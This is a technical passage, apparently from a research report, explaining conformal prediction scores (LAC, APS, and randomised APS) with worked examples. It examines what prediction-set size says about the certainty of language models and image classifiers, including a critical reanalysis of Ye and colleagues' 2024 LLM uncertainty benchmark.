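This unevenness results from keeping the sets small. Sadinle and colleagues proved that, when the probabilities are the true ones, a single cut-off gives the smallest average set for a given coverage. Each option kept adds one to the total size and its own probability to the total coverage. Keeping the most probable options first, whichever questions they belong to, therefore reaches the target with the fewest options, and many of those options are on easy questions. The proof doesn't extend to a model whose probabilities are wrong, so it is reasonable to expect LAC to give the smallest sets for language models, but this isn't proven.

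No method can fix this completely. Sadinle and colleagues cite a result showing that, when inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage for every input without assumptions about the data must always return all the options. A more modest aim is coverage within each group, such as each exam subject. Campos and colleagues describe "Mondrian" conformal predictors, which reach the target coverage in every group by computing a separate threshold for each.

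However, each group then has fewer calibration questions. If 5,000 MMLU questions were spread evenly over the benchmark's 57 subjects, each subject would have about 88, and the standard deviation of its coverage would be around three percentage points. Pooling also has drawbacks. When Ye and colleagues replaced their five task-specific thresholds with one shared threshold, average set size rose for all 17 models, and the guarantee applied only to the mixture of tasks.

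### Adaptive prediction sets

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) starts from an imaginary model whose probabilities are exactly right. With that model, adding options from most to least probable until their total reaches 90% gives each question a set with at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer. The sets range from one option for easy questions to several for hard ones. Real models' probabilities are inexact, so the method still adds up probabilities but uses the calibration questions to set the required total. For example, sets might need to hold 97% of the probability to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

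This is the APS score (adaptive prediction sets). In the form that Ye and colleagues use, an option's score is the sum of its own probability and those of all options rated at least as likely:

$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,k) = \sum_{j:\, p_j(x) \ge p_k(x)} p_j(x)$$

In the calibration table above, the correct option on question 9 is the third most probable, so its APS score is 0.80 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.97. On question 1 the correct option is the most probable, so its score is its own probability, 0.96. The nine scores, in table order, are 0.96, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.97. The eighth smallest is 0.96.

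On the first test question, the running totals are 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00, so APS keeps A and B. On the second, they are 0.45, 0.77, 0.92 and 1.00, so APS keeps A, B and C. Each set has one more option than under LAC.

The threshold of 0.96 comes from question 1, which the model answered correctly and with the most confidence. A larger score is meant to indicate a worse fit, but question 1 scores almost as high as question 9, where the model ranked the correct option third with a probability of 0.05. Under this version of APS, a correct answer's score is at least its own probability, so a very confident correct answer gets a high score.

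### Why APS covers too much

A confident model has many scores like that of question 1, which push the threshold close to 1. For example, suppose a question has six options with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.006, 0.003, 0.0009 and 0.0001. The running totals are 0.97, 0.99, 0.996, 0.999, 0.9999 and 1. With a threshold of 0.9995, APS keeps the first four options, although the second, third and fourth have a combined probability of only 2.9%. LAC keeps only the first option if its cut-off is above 0.02 and no higher than 0.97.

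These padded sets do not explain why APS covers more than it should, because the rank argument applies to every score, including this one. Zhang and Bates (2026) state in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* that expected coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1) if the scores are all different. With 5,000 calibration questions and a target of 90%, that limit is 90.02%. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher coverage of APS to its larger sets, and in one case they report coverage of 99.19%. The roughly nine points above the limit must come from ties between scores or from a departure from the plain rule (an inference made here, not one that Ye and colleagues draw).

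Ties are possible because computers store probabilities with limited precision, so some running totals round to exactly 1. If more than a tenth of the calibration scores rounded to 1, the threshold would be 1 and every set would hold all six options. The more likely cause is how implementations handle empty sets. With a threshold of 0.9995, a question whose top option has a probability of 0.9997 gets an empty set under the plain rule, because the first running total already exceeds the threshold. An empty set would be absurd for these questions, where the model is most certain, so implementations put back the top option, which is nearly always the correct answer.

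Suppose, for illustration, that the correct option scores above the threshold of 0.9995 on 10% of questions. This 10% consists of 4% where the model was wrong and 6% where it was right with a top probability above 0.9995. The plain rule misses all of these questions and covers 90%. Putting the top option back recovers the 6% and raises coverage to 96%. The threshold stays the same because the recovered questions were counted as misses during calibration, so the remaining questions keep their padded sets.

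Implementations differ in how they avoid empty sets. The formula in Angelopoulos and Bates always adds one option beyond those whose running total is below the threshold, which would give five options in the example instead of four. The code printed beside the formula leaves out this extra option. "APS set size" may therefore mean slightly different things in different papers.

### The random step

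The original APS score in Romano and colleagues includes a random element. Their example has three classes with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a target coverage of 50%. Always keeping the most likely class would give 60% coverage, so to reach exactly 50%, the method keeps that class with probability 5/6 and otherwise returns an empty set.

In general, the method draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each question and counts only that fraction of the option's own probability:

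$$s_{\text{rand}}(x,k) = \sum_{j:\, p_j(x) > p_k(x)} p_j(x) + U\,p_k(x)$$

A correct top option with a probability of 0.96 now scores anywhere from 0 to 0.96 instead of always scoring 0.96. Confident right answers no longer pile up at the top of the list, so the threshold falls. One set of draws for the nine calibration questions might be:

| Question | APS score | *U* | Randomised score |
|---|---|---|---|
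| 1 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

The eighth smallest score is now 0.68. On the first test question, A stays if 0.88 × *U* is at most 0.68, which happens 77% of the time, and B never does. The three methods compare as follows:

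| | LAC | APS | Randomised APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| First test question | A | A, B | A (77% of draws) or empty |
| Second test question | A, B | A, B, C | A, B (72% of draws) or A |

Randomised scores almost never tie, so if empty sets are left empty, coverage must be within 1/(*n* + 1) of the target. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) tested this version on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a target of 90%, coverage was 90.0% for eight of the nine classifiers and 90.1% for the other.

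Randomised APS also comes closer to equal coverage for easy and hard questions. In the earlier example with two kinds of question and exactly correct probabilities, its threshold would be 0.80 and coverage would be 80% on both kinds. Sets would average 0.84 options for easy questions and 2.5 for hard ones, or 1.67 overall, against 1.5 for LAC. Romano and colleagues found a similar pattern when they supplied the true probabilities in a simulation with ten classes. APS maintained its coverage even in the worst-covered slice of the data, while a single cut-off fell well short, and the APS sets were slightly larger.

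The result is less exact when the probabilities are estimated. For one ImageNet classifier, Angelopoulos and colleagues grouped images by the size of their randomised APS set. Coverage was 88% for sets with at most one class and 97% for sets with more than 100. The sets were also large, averaging 10.4 classes, because the order of the very improbable classes was mostly noise. Such noise can enlarge a set less when a question has only six options.

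A drawback of randomisation is that a model can return different sets for the same question on different runs. Angelopoulos and Bates say that practitioners usually leave randomisation out.

### Empty sets

LAC returns an empty set when no option reaches the cut-off. With the nine calibration questions and an error rate of 40% instead of 20%, the threshold is the sixth smallest score, 0.40, and the cut-off is 0.60. The set for the first test question still contains A, but the set for the second is empty because its top probability is 0.45.

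Empty sets follow from the coverage target, even though the model has some idea of the answer. The model in the example was right on six of the nine calibration questions, which is already more than the 60% coverage requested, so the method has to leave out some correct answers. If every set contained at least the top option, coverage could not be lower than accuracy. With an allowed error rate of 10%, a model with 95% accuracy must therefore have some empty sets or cover more than 90%. This is normal for the leading models on MMLU at the usual error rate.

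Which questions get empty sets depends on the score. Under LAC, they are the questions with the lowest top probabilities, while under APS without the random step, they are those with the highest. Under randomised APS, they are a random selection of the questions whose top probability is above the threshold.

Ye and colleagues replace every empty set with the single most probable option, for both LAC and APS. In the example with a 40% error rate, both test questions then have a set size of 1, although the model gives its top option a probability of 0.88 on one and 0.45 on the other. With this rule, coverage can't fall below accuracy. For example, their most accurate model on the reading comprehension task had an accuracy of 91.52%, LAC coverage of 91.57%, and an average set size of 1.00.

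Sadinle and colleagues had proposed the same repair under the name "filling with a baseline classifier". They call it fast and simple but warn that it can hide truly ambiguous questions. They prefer a slower method that gradually lowers the cut-offs until no set is empty, which can leave an ambiguous question with two or more options. Chau and colleagues add that an empty set can be a useful warning, for example that an input is unlike anything in the calibration data, and that filling it in removes the warning. The repair is sensible for someone who wants a shortlist, since an empty one is no help. But it makes certainty harder to measure, because a set size of 1 can then mean either a confident answer or the lack of one.

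### When the subjects differ

If the calibration questions come from one subject and the test questions from another, exchangeability fails and the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the nine calibration questions were about geography and the test questions are about law. The LAC cut-off is still 0.30. If the model gives the correct option a probability of at least 0.30 on only 60% of the law questions, coverage is 60%, not 80%. When the calibration subject is harder than the test subject, coverage is usually too high and the sets are larger than necessary.

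Accurate probabilities wouldn't prevent this under LAC. In the example with easy and hard questions, calibrating on the easy ones alone gives a cut-off of 0.95. No option on a hard question has a probability near that, so every set is empty and coverage is zero, or 40% if the top option is added to each empty set. Randomised APS would do much better, because with exactly correct probabilities its threshold is close to 0.80 in every subject. Real models' probabilities aren't exactly correct, and the size of the error varies by subject, as it did for GPT-3 on MMLU.

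A more general result limits how much coverage can be lost. Campos and colleagues give it in a weighted form, and with equal weights it becomes

$$P(\text{set contains the correct option}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i)$$

*Z* is the whole sequence of calibration questions followed by the test question, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the test question and calibration question *i* swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is 0 if the swap leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged, and 1 if no sequence can occur in both versions. For exchangeable questions, every term is zero and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the test question makes the bound tighter. The bound has limited practical use for exam questions, because nobody knows these distances for two school subjects,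 and if they are large, it gives no useful guarantee.

The dependable remedy is to recalibrate on questions from the new subject. Angelopoulos and colleagues did the equivalent with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs on which their image classifiers were less accurate. ResNet-152's accuracy, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67%. After they recalibrated on 5,000 of the new images, its APS coverage was again 90.0%, but its average set grew from 10.4 classes to 27.2.

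## What the size of a prediction set measures

Accurate models don't always have small prediction sets, although ResNet-152's sets grew on photographs where it was less accurate. Accuracy depends only on how often a model ranks the correct option first. Set size also depends on where the correct option ranks on the questions where it isn't first, because the sets have to include it on most of those too.

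### How far down the correct option falls

Suppose two models answer four-option questions, and each gives its options the same four probabilities on every question, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the order of the options changes. The correct option ranks as follows:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

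Model A is right far more often than Model B, yet its prediction sets are almost twice as large. Model A's top three options contain the correct one on 86.7% of questions, 3.3 points short of 90% coverage. Including the fourth option on every question would add 13.3 points, so the sets include it on only a random quarter of questions and average 3.25 options. Model B's top option is correct on 40% of questions, and its second option is correct on the other 60%. Reaching 90% coverage takes 50 of those 60 points, so the sets include the second option on five questions in six and average 1.83 options.

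Huang, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, prove the general rule for scores that depend only on an option's rank. Let $A_k$ be the share of questions on which the correct option is among the top *k*, and let *k* be the smallest number for which $A_k$ reaches the target. Then

$$\text{average set size} = k-1+\frac{1-\alpha-A_{k-1}}{A_k-A_{k-1}}$$

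The fraction comes from the random choice at the boundary. Without that choice, Model A's sets would always have four options and Model B's would always have two.

Model B is unusual because its second choice is right more often than its first. Model C is more plausible. It ranks the correct option first on 50% of questions, second on 45% and third on 5%, and its average set size is 1.89. Like Model B, it is less accurate than Model A but has much smaller sets.

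Huang and colleagues conclude that more accurate models produce smaller sets when the score uses only ranks. This held for the seven image classifiers they tried, but their theorem doesn't guarantee it for ordinary accuracy. Set size depends on $A_k$ near the target coverage, so the less accurate model can produce smaller sets, as models A and C show.

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

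Real models' probabilities are more spread out on some questions than on others, which also affects set size. A hypothetical Model D puts nearly all its probability on the correct option on 46.7% of questions and gives all four options equal probabilities on the rest. Guessing on the rest adds 13.3 percentage points, so its accuracy is 60%. When it misses, the correct option is equally likely to rank second, third or fourth. Model A has the same accuracy and the same even spread of misses. But LAC can keep a single option on each of Model D's easy questions and include more options on the hard ones, so Model D's average set size is 2.20, against 3.25 for Model A.

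A formula in Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, covers both effects. With a large calibration set, it reduces to

$$\text{average set size} \approx \sum_k P\bigl(s(X,k) \le \hat q\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over all the options. The scores of the correct options determine the threshold $\hat q$, and the scores of all the options, right and wrong, determine how many pass it. Small sets therefore require correct options to score lower than wrong ones across the whole benchmark, and not merely within each question.

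Set size also depends on the scoring rule. Huang and colleagues tested 12 image classifiers on ImageNet at 90% coverage. APS sets averaged 20.95 classes, while a score that replaces all but the top probability with ranks gave sets averaging 2.98 for the same classifiers and photographs. In the test with seven classifiers, APS also gave ResNeXt101 larger sets than the less accurate ResNet152, because APS adds up the small probabilities on unlikely classes. This reversal disappeared when the score used only ranks. Before reading a larger set as a sign of lower certainty, one has to check that the scoring rule didn't cause the difference.

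### From guessing to saturation

If sets are based on ranks alone and accuracy *a* is below 90%, the sets must cover a share (0.9 − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the questions the model gets wrong to reach 90% coverage overall. If the correct option always ranks second on those questions, this share is also the average number of options in a set beyond the top-ranked one. If the correct option is equally likely to rank second, third or fourth, the average is three times as large.

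| Accuracy | Correct option otherwise second | Otherwise spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.87 | 3.60 |
| 60% | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 80% | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 85% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 3.60 in the first row is the set size of a guesser. Each of four equally likely options adds 25 points of coverage, so reaching 90% takes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 options on average. The two weakest models in the main comparison of Ye and colleagues have set sizes close to this. Averaged over the five tasks, MPT-7B has an accuracy of 27.18% and a set size of 3.57, and Falcon-7B has 24.84% and 3.75. Their questions list six options, but only four can be correct, so 3.6 is the baseline for a guesser who rules out the other two. A model that doesn't rule them out can have larger sets. InternLM-7B's sets average 4.47 options on the summarisation task, so some of them must include options that are never correct.

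At the other end of the table, the two columns have the same values. Once accuracy exceeds 90%, the top option alone provides enough coverage, so the correct option's rank on the remaining questions no longer matters. Huang and colleagues' formula then gives 0.9 divided by the accuracy, which is between 0.9 and 1. If empty sets are filled with the top option, the result is 1.

Real LAC sets behave in much the same way. Ye and colleagues, who fill empty sets, report average sizes of 1.00 and 1.01 for Qwen-14B on the two tasks where its accuracy was at least 91%. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024), which includes empty sets in the average, reports 0.91 for two image classifiers with accuracies of 94.6% and 95.3%. Every set that contains the correct class has at least one member, so average size can't be lower than coverage, and 0.91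 is nearly the minimum.

LAC saturates completely when its cut-off rises above 0.5. Two options can't both have a probability above 0.5, so every set then has one option or none. This happens if the model gives the correct option a probability above 0.5 on more than 90% of the calibration questions. APS doesn't saturate in the same way. Qwen-14B's APS sets on the same two tasks averaged 2.47 and 3.03 options, mostly because of how APS scores confident correct answers.

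The leading models now consistently score above 90% on MMLU, so LAC set size can barely distinguish them at the usual error rate. MMLU-Pro is close to the same saturation point, with the top 15 models in the *AI Index Report 2026* all above 87% and the best at 91.2%. On its ten-option questions, the same calculation gives a model with 87% accuracy a set size between 1.23 and 3.08 options, depending on whether, when its first choice is wrong, the correct option always ranks second or is spread evenly over the other nine places. The best model's sets would already have about one option.

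A lower error rate would separate the models again. At 5%, a model with 91.2% accuracy would need between 1.43 and 4.89 options per question on average on MMLU-Pro. The set sizes would depend on the hardest few percent of questions, where mistakes in the answer key matter most. If the key were wrong on 5% of questions, even a perfect model would need to include some wrong answers to reach coverage above 95%.

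### Entropy and overconfidence

Perplexity, the effective number of options a model hasn't ruled out, looks like a set size too. Ye and colleagues tested how well it works as one, using InternLM-7B:

| Task | Coverage, conformal | Coverage, perplexity | Set size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (MMLU) | 90.68% | 83.44% | 3.49 | 2.89 |
| Reading comprehension | 93.28% | 95.48% | 2.19 | 2.39 |
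| Commonsense inference | 90.10% | 96.25% | 3.28 | 3.97 |
| Dialogue response selection | 90.40% | 86.80% | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| Summarisation | 90.34% | 87.13% | 4.47 | 4.33 |

Averaged over the five tasks, set size (3.41) and perplexity (3.40) are almost the same, but they differ on individual tasks. On MMLU, sets as large as the perplexity cover only 83.44% of questions, because the model's probabilities are more concentrated than its knowledge justifies. On commonsense inference, such sets cover more questions than they need to. Perplexity can't correct for either problem because, unlike the conformal threshold, it doesn't depend on the right answers.

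Ye and colleagues offer a second, much weaker comparison as evidence that conformal prediction is more reliable. They computed ECE using set size, entropy and top probability in turn as the measure of confidence, and got averages of 8.35%, 8.46% and 8.61%. On MMLU all three were 15.83%. Differences this small for a single model don't favour any of the measures.

The contrast between entropy and set size is clearest when the softmax temperature changes. Softmax divides every logit by the temperature before taking exponentials. At a temperature of 1, logits of 3.81, 0.92, 0.41 and 0 give probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, with a perplexity of 1.53. At a temperature of 0.2, the top probability is almost exactly 1 and the perplexity is 1.00. At a temperature of 10, the top probability is 0.32 and the perplexity is 3.95. Accuracy is the same at all three temperatures because the order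 of the options doesn't change.

Ye and colleagues varied InternLM-7B's temperature over this same range, from 0.2 to 10. Perplexity changed greatly, while conformal set size and coverage stayed fairly stable. That stability is expected, because the threshold is recomputed at each temperature. With two options per question, LAC sets wouldn't change, because an option's probability depends only on the gap between the two logits and rises with that gap at any temperature.

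With more options, changing the temperature can slightly alter how questions rank by the probability of their top option. Suppose the top option in one question has a probability of 0.50 and its only rival also has 0.50, while the top option in another has 0.48 and its rivals have 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17. Halving the temperature leaves the first top option at 0.50 but raises the second to 0.72, which reverses their order.

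Ye and colleagues write that conformal prediction "penalizes" the overconfidence caused by a low temperature "by producing large prediction sets". Their own result points to a weaker effect, since the sets stay about the same size or grow only slightly as the model becomes more overconfident.

Overconfidence that is similar on all questions hardly affects set size. If Model A's probabilities on every question are 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, its confidence matches its 60% accuracy and its ECE is zero. If they are 0.97, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005, its ECE is 0.37, but its set size is still 3.25 because the ranks are the same. Set size does increase when the model is especially confident on questions it gets wrong, because wrong options then score better than many correct ones.

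Overconfidence can make APS sets smaller. Dabah and Tirer adjusted the temperatures of several overconfident image classifiers to make their probabilities better calibrated. For a ResNet50 classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the LAC set size fell from 1.62 to 1.57, but the size of randomised APS sets rose from 5.31 to 9.14. APS coverage also became more even across classes. In the 5% of classes where it was furthest from 90%, the average gap fell from 12.6 to 9.0 points.

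*Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the growth in set size. For APS without the random step, it derives an upper limit on the average set size that falls as the temperature falls, and it proposes tuning the probabilities to make the sets smaller. Set size can change less with six options than with 100, and Ye and colleagues' results were fairly stable. But someone could still try sharpening a language model's probabilities to make it look more certain by this measure, which would make its stated confidence less trustworthy.

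### Accuracy by set size

Within a single model, set size does help to predict which answers are right. Ye and colleagues grouped InternLM-7B's MMLU questions by the number of options in the prediction set and measured accuracy in each group:

| Options in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 80.39% | 59.77% | 40.55% | 40.07% | 31.50% | 13.43% |
| APS | 92.69% | 82.21% | 63.70% | 41.71% | 34.92% | none |
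| Average | 86.54% | 70.99% | 52.12% | 40.89% | 33.21% | 13.42% |

Accuracy falls steadily from 86.54% when the prediction set has one option to 13.42% when it has six. The last figure comes from LAC alone, because APS never kept all six options. It is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers, perhaps because few questions had six-option sets or because the model's top choice was sometimes an option that is never correct.

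The first column of figures also gives the coverage of one-option sets. Such a set contains only the model's top option, so it covers the correct answer exactly when the model is right. LAC's one-option sets covered the correct answer 80.39% of the time, almost ten points below the target. Its sets as a whole still reached 90% because coverage was higher on questions with larger sets.

The table compares questions for one model, so it can't show that a model with larger sets is less accurate than one with smaller sets. It also doesn't show that set size predicts errors better than entropy or top probability, since a LAC set is computed from the same probabilities.

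Set size and entropy don't always identify the same cases as uncertain. In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) used a form of conformal prediction that allows for disagreement among the people who label the data. They found only a weak correlation between a galaxy's set size and its entropy, and suggest that the two capture different aspects of uncertainty. But the sets and the entropies came from two different neural networks, which could also explain part of the mismatch.

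### What information theory adds

Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, connect set size to Shannon entropy through list decoding, a method from communication theory in which the receiver of a garbled message returns a list of candidates instead of one. A prediction set is such a list. Their simplest result is an upper limit on the entropy of the correct answer *Y* given the input *X*. With *K* options, a set *C* of size |*C*| and many calibration questions, it is approximately

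$$H(Y\mid X) \le h(\alpha) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2(K-|C|)\mid \text{miss}\bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2|C|\mid \text{hit}\bigr]$$

A hit means the set contains the correct option, and a miss means it doesn't. One way to understand the bound is to imagine sending the correct answer to someone who already has the prediction set. The first part of the message indicates whether the set contains the answer. This takes *h*(α) bits on average, where α is the error rate and *h* is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. At an error rate of 10%, that is 0.47 bits. The second part identifies the answer among the options in the set or, after a miss, among the remaining options. Identifying one option in a larger set takes more bits.

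*H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty in the data, which is zero for an exam question whatever the model does, because the question has one correct answer. The bound is more useful for exams if *X* stands for the model's probabilities instead of the question. The argument still works, because the prediction set depends only on those probabilities. The bound then limits how uncertain the answer remains to someone who sees the probabilities but can't answer the question.

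The remaining uncertainty is 1.60 bits for Model A, whose output gives only a ranking, and 0.97 bits for Model B. The bound is 2.00 bits for Model A and 1.46 bits for Model B. By this measure, too, the less accurate Model B gives more information about the answer. But the bound for Model A is no lower than the 2 bits of uncertainty for four equally likely options.

The bound is also only an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. Smaller sets at similar coverage tighten that limit, and *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to language models, uses this to argue that set size is more than a cosmetic quantity. But large sets don't prove that much uncertainty remains, because they can also come from a scoring rule that makes poor use of the model's probabilities.

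Zhang and Bates get closer to an exact relationship. They start from a loss that adds the size of the set to a penalty for missing the correct option:

$$\text{loss} = |C| + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbf{1}(\text{correct option not in } C)$$

With λ = 0.25, a miss adds as much to the loss as four extra options. Keeping an option adds 1, and leaving it out adds its probability divided by λ on average, so the best set contains every option with a probability of at least λ. This is a LAC set with λ as its cut-off. If the true probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the best set keeps only the first option, and its expected loss is 1 + 0.10/0.25 = 1.4. If they are 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, the best set keeps the first two options, and its expected loss is 2 + 0.42/0.25 = 3.68.

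The smallest possible loss changes with λ, and its average over all values of λ between 0 and 1 turns out to be Shannon entropy plus one. An option with probability *p* costs 1 for every λ up to *p*, and *p*/λ above that. Averaging gives

$$\int_0^1 \min\left(1, \frac{p}{\lambda}\right) d\lambda = p - p\ln p$$

Over the options, the first term sums to 1 and the second to the entropy in nats. The averages for the two examples are 1.43 and 2.37. Entropy thus gives equal weight to every possible cut-off, while conformal set size depends mainly on the region around a single cut-off.

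Zhang and Bates then show that when a model is given more input, such as a sharp photograph instead of a blurred one, the reduction in average set size lies between two information measures built from this loss. The limits include terms for calibration noise and errors in the model's probabilities. This supports using set size to measure the value of extra input. Comparing two language models on the same questions is a different problem, because a large part of the difference between the models is in their probability errors, which the theorem treats as slack in the limits.

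Their experiments show that choosing input features for accuracy and choosing them for small prediction sets can lead to different results. On an artificial data set with 40 classes, they added features one at a time, picking each either for the gain in accuracy or for the reduction in LAC set size. Averaged over the steps, choosing for accuracy gave 76.8% accuracy and sets of 3.61 classes, while choosing for set size gave 75.0% accuracy and sets of 2.24 classes. The method with larger sets also ranked the correct class below the top five more often, with the correct class in the top five 91.4% of the time, compared with 95.2% when choosing for set size. The pattern was much weaker on a real data set of printed capital letters in different fonts, where choosing for accuracy gave 76.3% accuracy and sets of 2.88 classes, and choosing for set size gave 75.6% and 2.75.

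### One error rate at a time

Chau and colleagues object that set size is a coarse summary. For a question with *K* options, it can take at most *K* + 1 values. Two questions can also have identical sets even if the rejected options were close to the cut-off on one and far below it on the other. The p-values of all the options preserve that difference and determine the set at every error rate.

They tested this with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, by checking whether uncertainty was higher on photographs from CIFAR-100 than on familiar ones. A measure that averages the logarithm of set size over all error rates had an AUROC of 86.2%, and entropy had 85.7%. Set size had 82.8% at an error rate of 1%, 53.9% at 5% and exactly 50%, no better than chance, at 10%. The last result is probably because every set contained exactly one option. They do not give this explanation,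 but they used LAC and filled empty sets, so a cut-off above 0.5 would have that effect on familiar and unfamiliar photographs alike.

The objection matters less for comparing models than for comparing questions, because an average over 5,000 questions can take many more than *K* + 1 values and so can reflect small differences between models. But averaging doesn't remove the dependence on the error rate. At an error rate of 10%, Model A's sets are larger than Model C's, with 3.25 options on average against 1.89. At 40%, the averages are exactly 1 for Model A and 1.22 for Model C, so Model A now appears more certain.

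Such a change of order may be uncommon in practice. When Ye and colleagues varied the error rate from 5% to 30%, the three Llama-2 models kept the same order, and the largest model always had the smallest sets. But these models come from one family and differ mainly in size, and ranking them by average accuracy gives the same order. A pair like A and C, which accuracy and set size rank differently, would be a harder test.

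The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) reports that if the best possible prediction set for one input is larger than for another at every error rate, then the probabilities for the first are more spread out in a precise mathematical sense. A larger set at a single error rate doesn't imply this. Model A has larger sets than Model C at a 10% error rate and smaller ones at 40%, so neither model is more certain than the other in general.

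## The 2024 benchmark and its reversals

Models A and C are invented. The evidence that real language models behave this way comes mostly from a paper by Ye and colleagues in the NeurIPS 2024 datasets and benchmarks track. They name four pairs of models in which the more accurate model has the larger prediction sets. Their set sizes are averages over two scoring rules, but the appendix also reports each rule separately. Under LAC alone, three of the four reversals disappear. All four disappear when the questions offer only the four options that can be correct.

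### The design

The benchmark has five tasks, each with 10,000 multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Source | What the model has to choose | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | MMLU | The answer to an exam question | 5 |
| Reading comprehension | CosmosQA | An answer that requires reading between the lines of an everyday story | 5 |
| Commonsense inference | HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of an event | 5 |
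| Dialogue response selection | HaluDial | The most suitable reply in a conversation | 3 |
| Summarisation | HaluSum | The accurate summary of a news article | 1 |

For MMLU, Ye and colleagues drew 2,500 questions from each of four broad areas: humanities, social sciences, science and engineering, and everything else. HaluDial and HaluSum both come from HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up content, and originally had two options per question. Ye and colleagues added two more, taken at random from other questions. Each summarisation question therefore has two summaries written for the article and two written for other articles.

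They then added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question in all five tasks. Half of each task's questions are for calibration and half for testing, with the error rate set to 10%. Each published set size is the average of six results, one for each combination of two scoring rules (LAC and APS) and three prompts. Accuracy doesn't depend on the scoring rule, so it is an average over the three prompts only.

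The main comparison covers 11 open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and further tests cover models with 1.8 to 72 billion. All date from 2023 or early 2024, so the findings may not describe current models. Ye and colleagues give no error bars, even though some of the differences they discuss are only a few hundredths of an option.

### Three findings

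The first finding is that models with higher accuracy may be less certain. The averages over the five tasks hardly show it:

| Model | Accuracy | Set size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.00% | 2.17 |
| Yi-6B | 68.97% | 2.36 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.74% | 2.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.14% | 2.43 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.42% | 2.56 |
| Qwen-7B | 59.87% | 2.63 |
| InternLM-7B | 49.31% | 3.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.53% | 3.09 |
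| DeepSeek-7B | 45.87% | 3.13 |
| MPT-7B | 27.18% | 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.84% | 3.75 |

Down the table, accuracy falls and set size rises, except at InternLM-7B. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, is 0.97 between the ranking by accuracy and the ranking by smallest sets (calculated for this report, as are the other correlations and the counts of reversals below). On individual tasks, it ranges from 0.81 for summarisation to 0.95 for HellaSwag. Accuracy and certainty are therefore strongly correlated in this benchmark, and the "inverse correlation" in the survey by Campos and colleagues can only describe particular pairs of models.

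Eleven models make 55 pairs, which gives 275 comparisons over the five tasks. In 34 of these, about one in eight, the more accurate model has the larger average prediction set. These reversals are enough to support the cautious statement on Ye and colleagues' conference slides that higher accuracy "does not necessarily indicate lower uncertainty".

The second finding is that a larger model may be less certain than a smaller one from the same family, although larger models are generally more certain. In the Qwen family, average set size falls from 3.38 options for Qwen-1.8B to 2.63 for Qwen-7B, 2.17 for Qwen-14B and 2.06 for Qwen-72B. The exceptions are on individual tasks. Qwen-7B has slightly larger sets than Qwen-1.8B on MMLU (3.26 against 3.20), and Qwen-72B has larger sets than Qwen-14B on reading comprehension (1.90 against 1.74) and dialogue (2.09 against 1.94), although it is more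 accurate on both.

The fuller results in Ye and colleagues' code repository include five model families in more than one size, which allows 60 comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family on the same task. The larger model has the larger sets in only five of them. Besides the three Qwen cases, these are Llama-2-70B against Llama-2-13B on summarisation (2.25 against 2.24) and Yi-34B against Yi-6B on HellaSwag (1.90 against 1.88). The Yi result is odd despite the small margin, because Yi-34B answers 93.98% of the questions correctly and Yi-6B only 76.50%.

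The third finding is that instruction tuning tends to increase set size. Ye and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, testing the chat versions with two prompt formats. When the prompt was converted to a chat format, accuracy fell and set size rose at all three model sizes. When the chat versions received the same prompt as the base models, set size still rose at all three sizes, though by less, while accuracy fell for the 70-billion-parameter model and rose for the two smaller ones.

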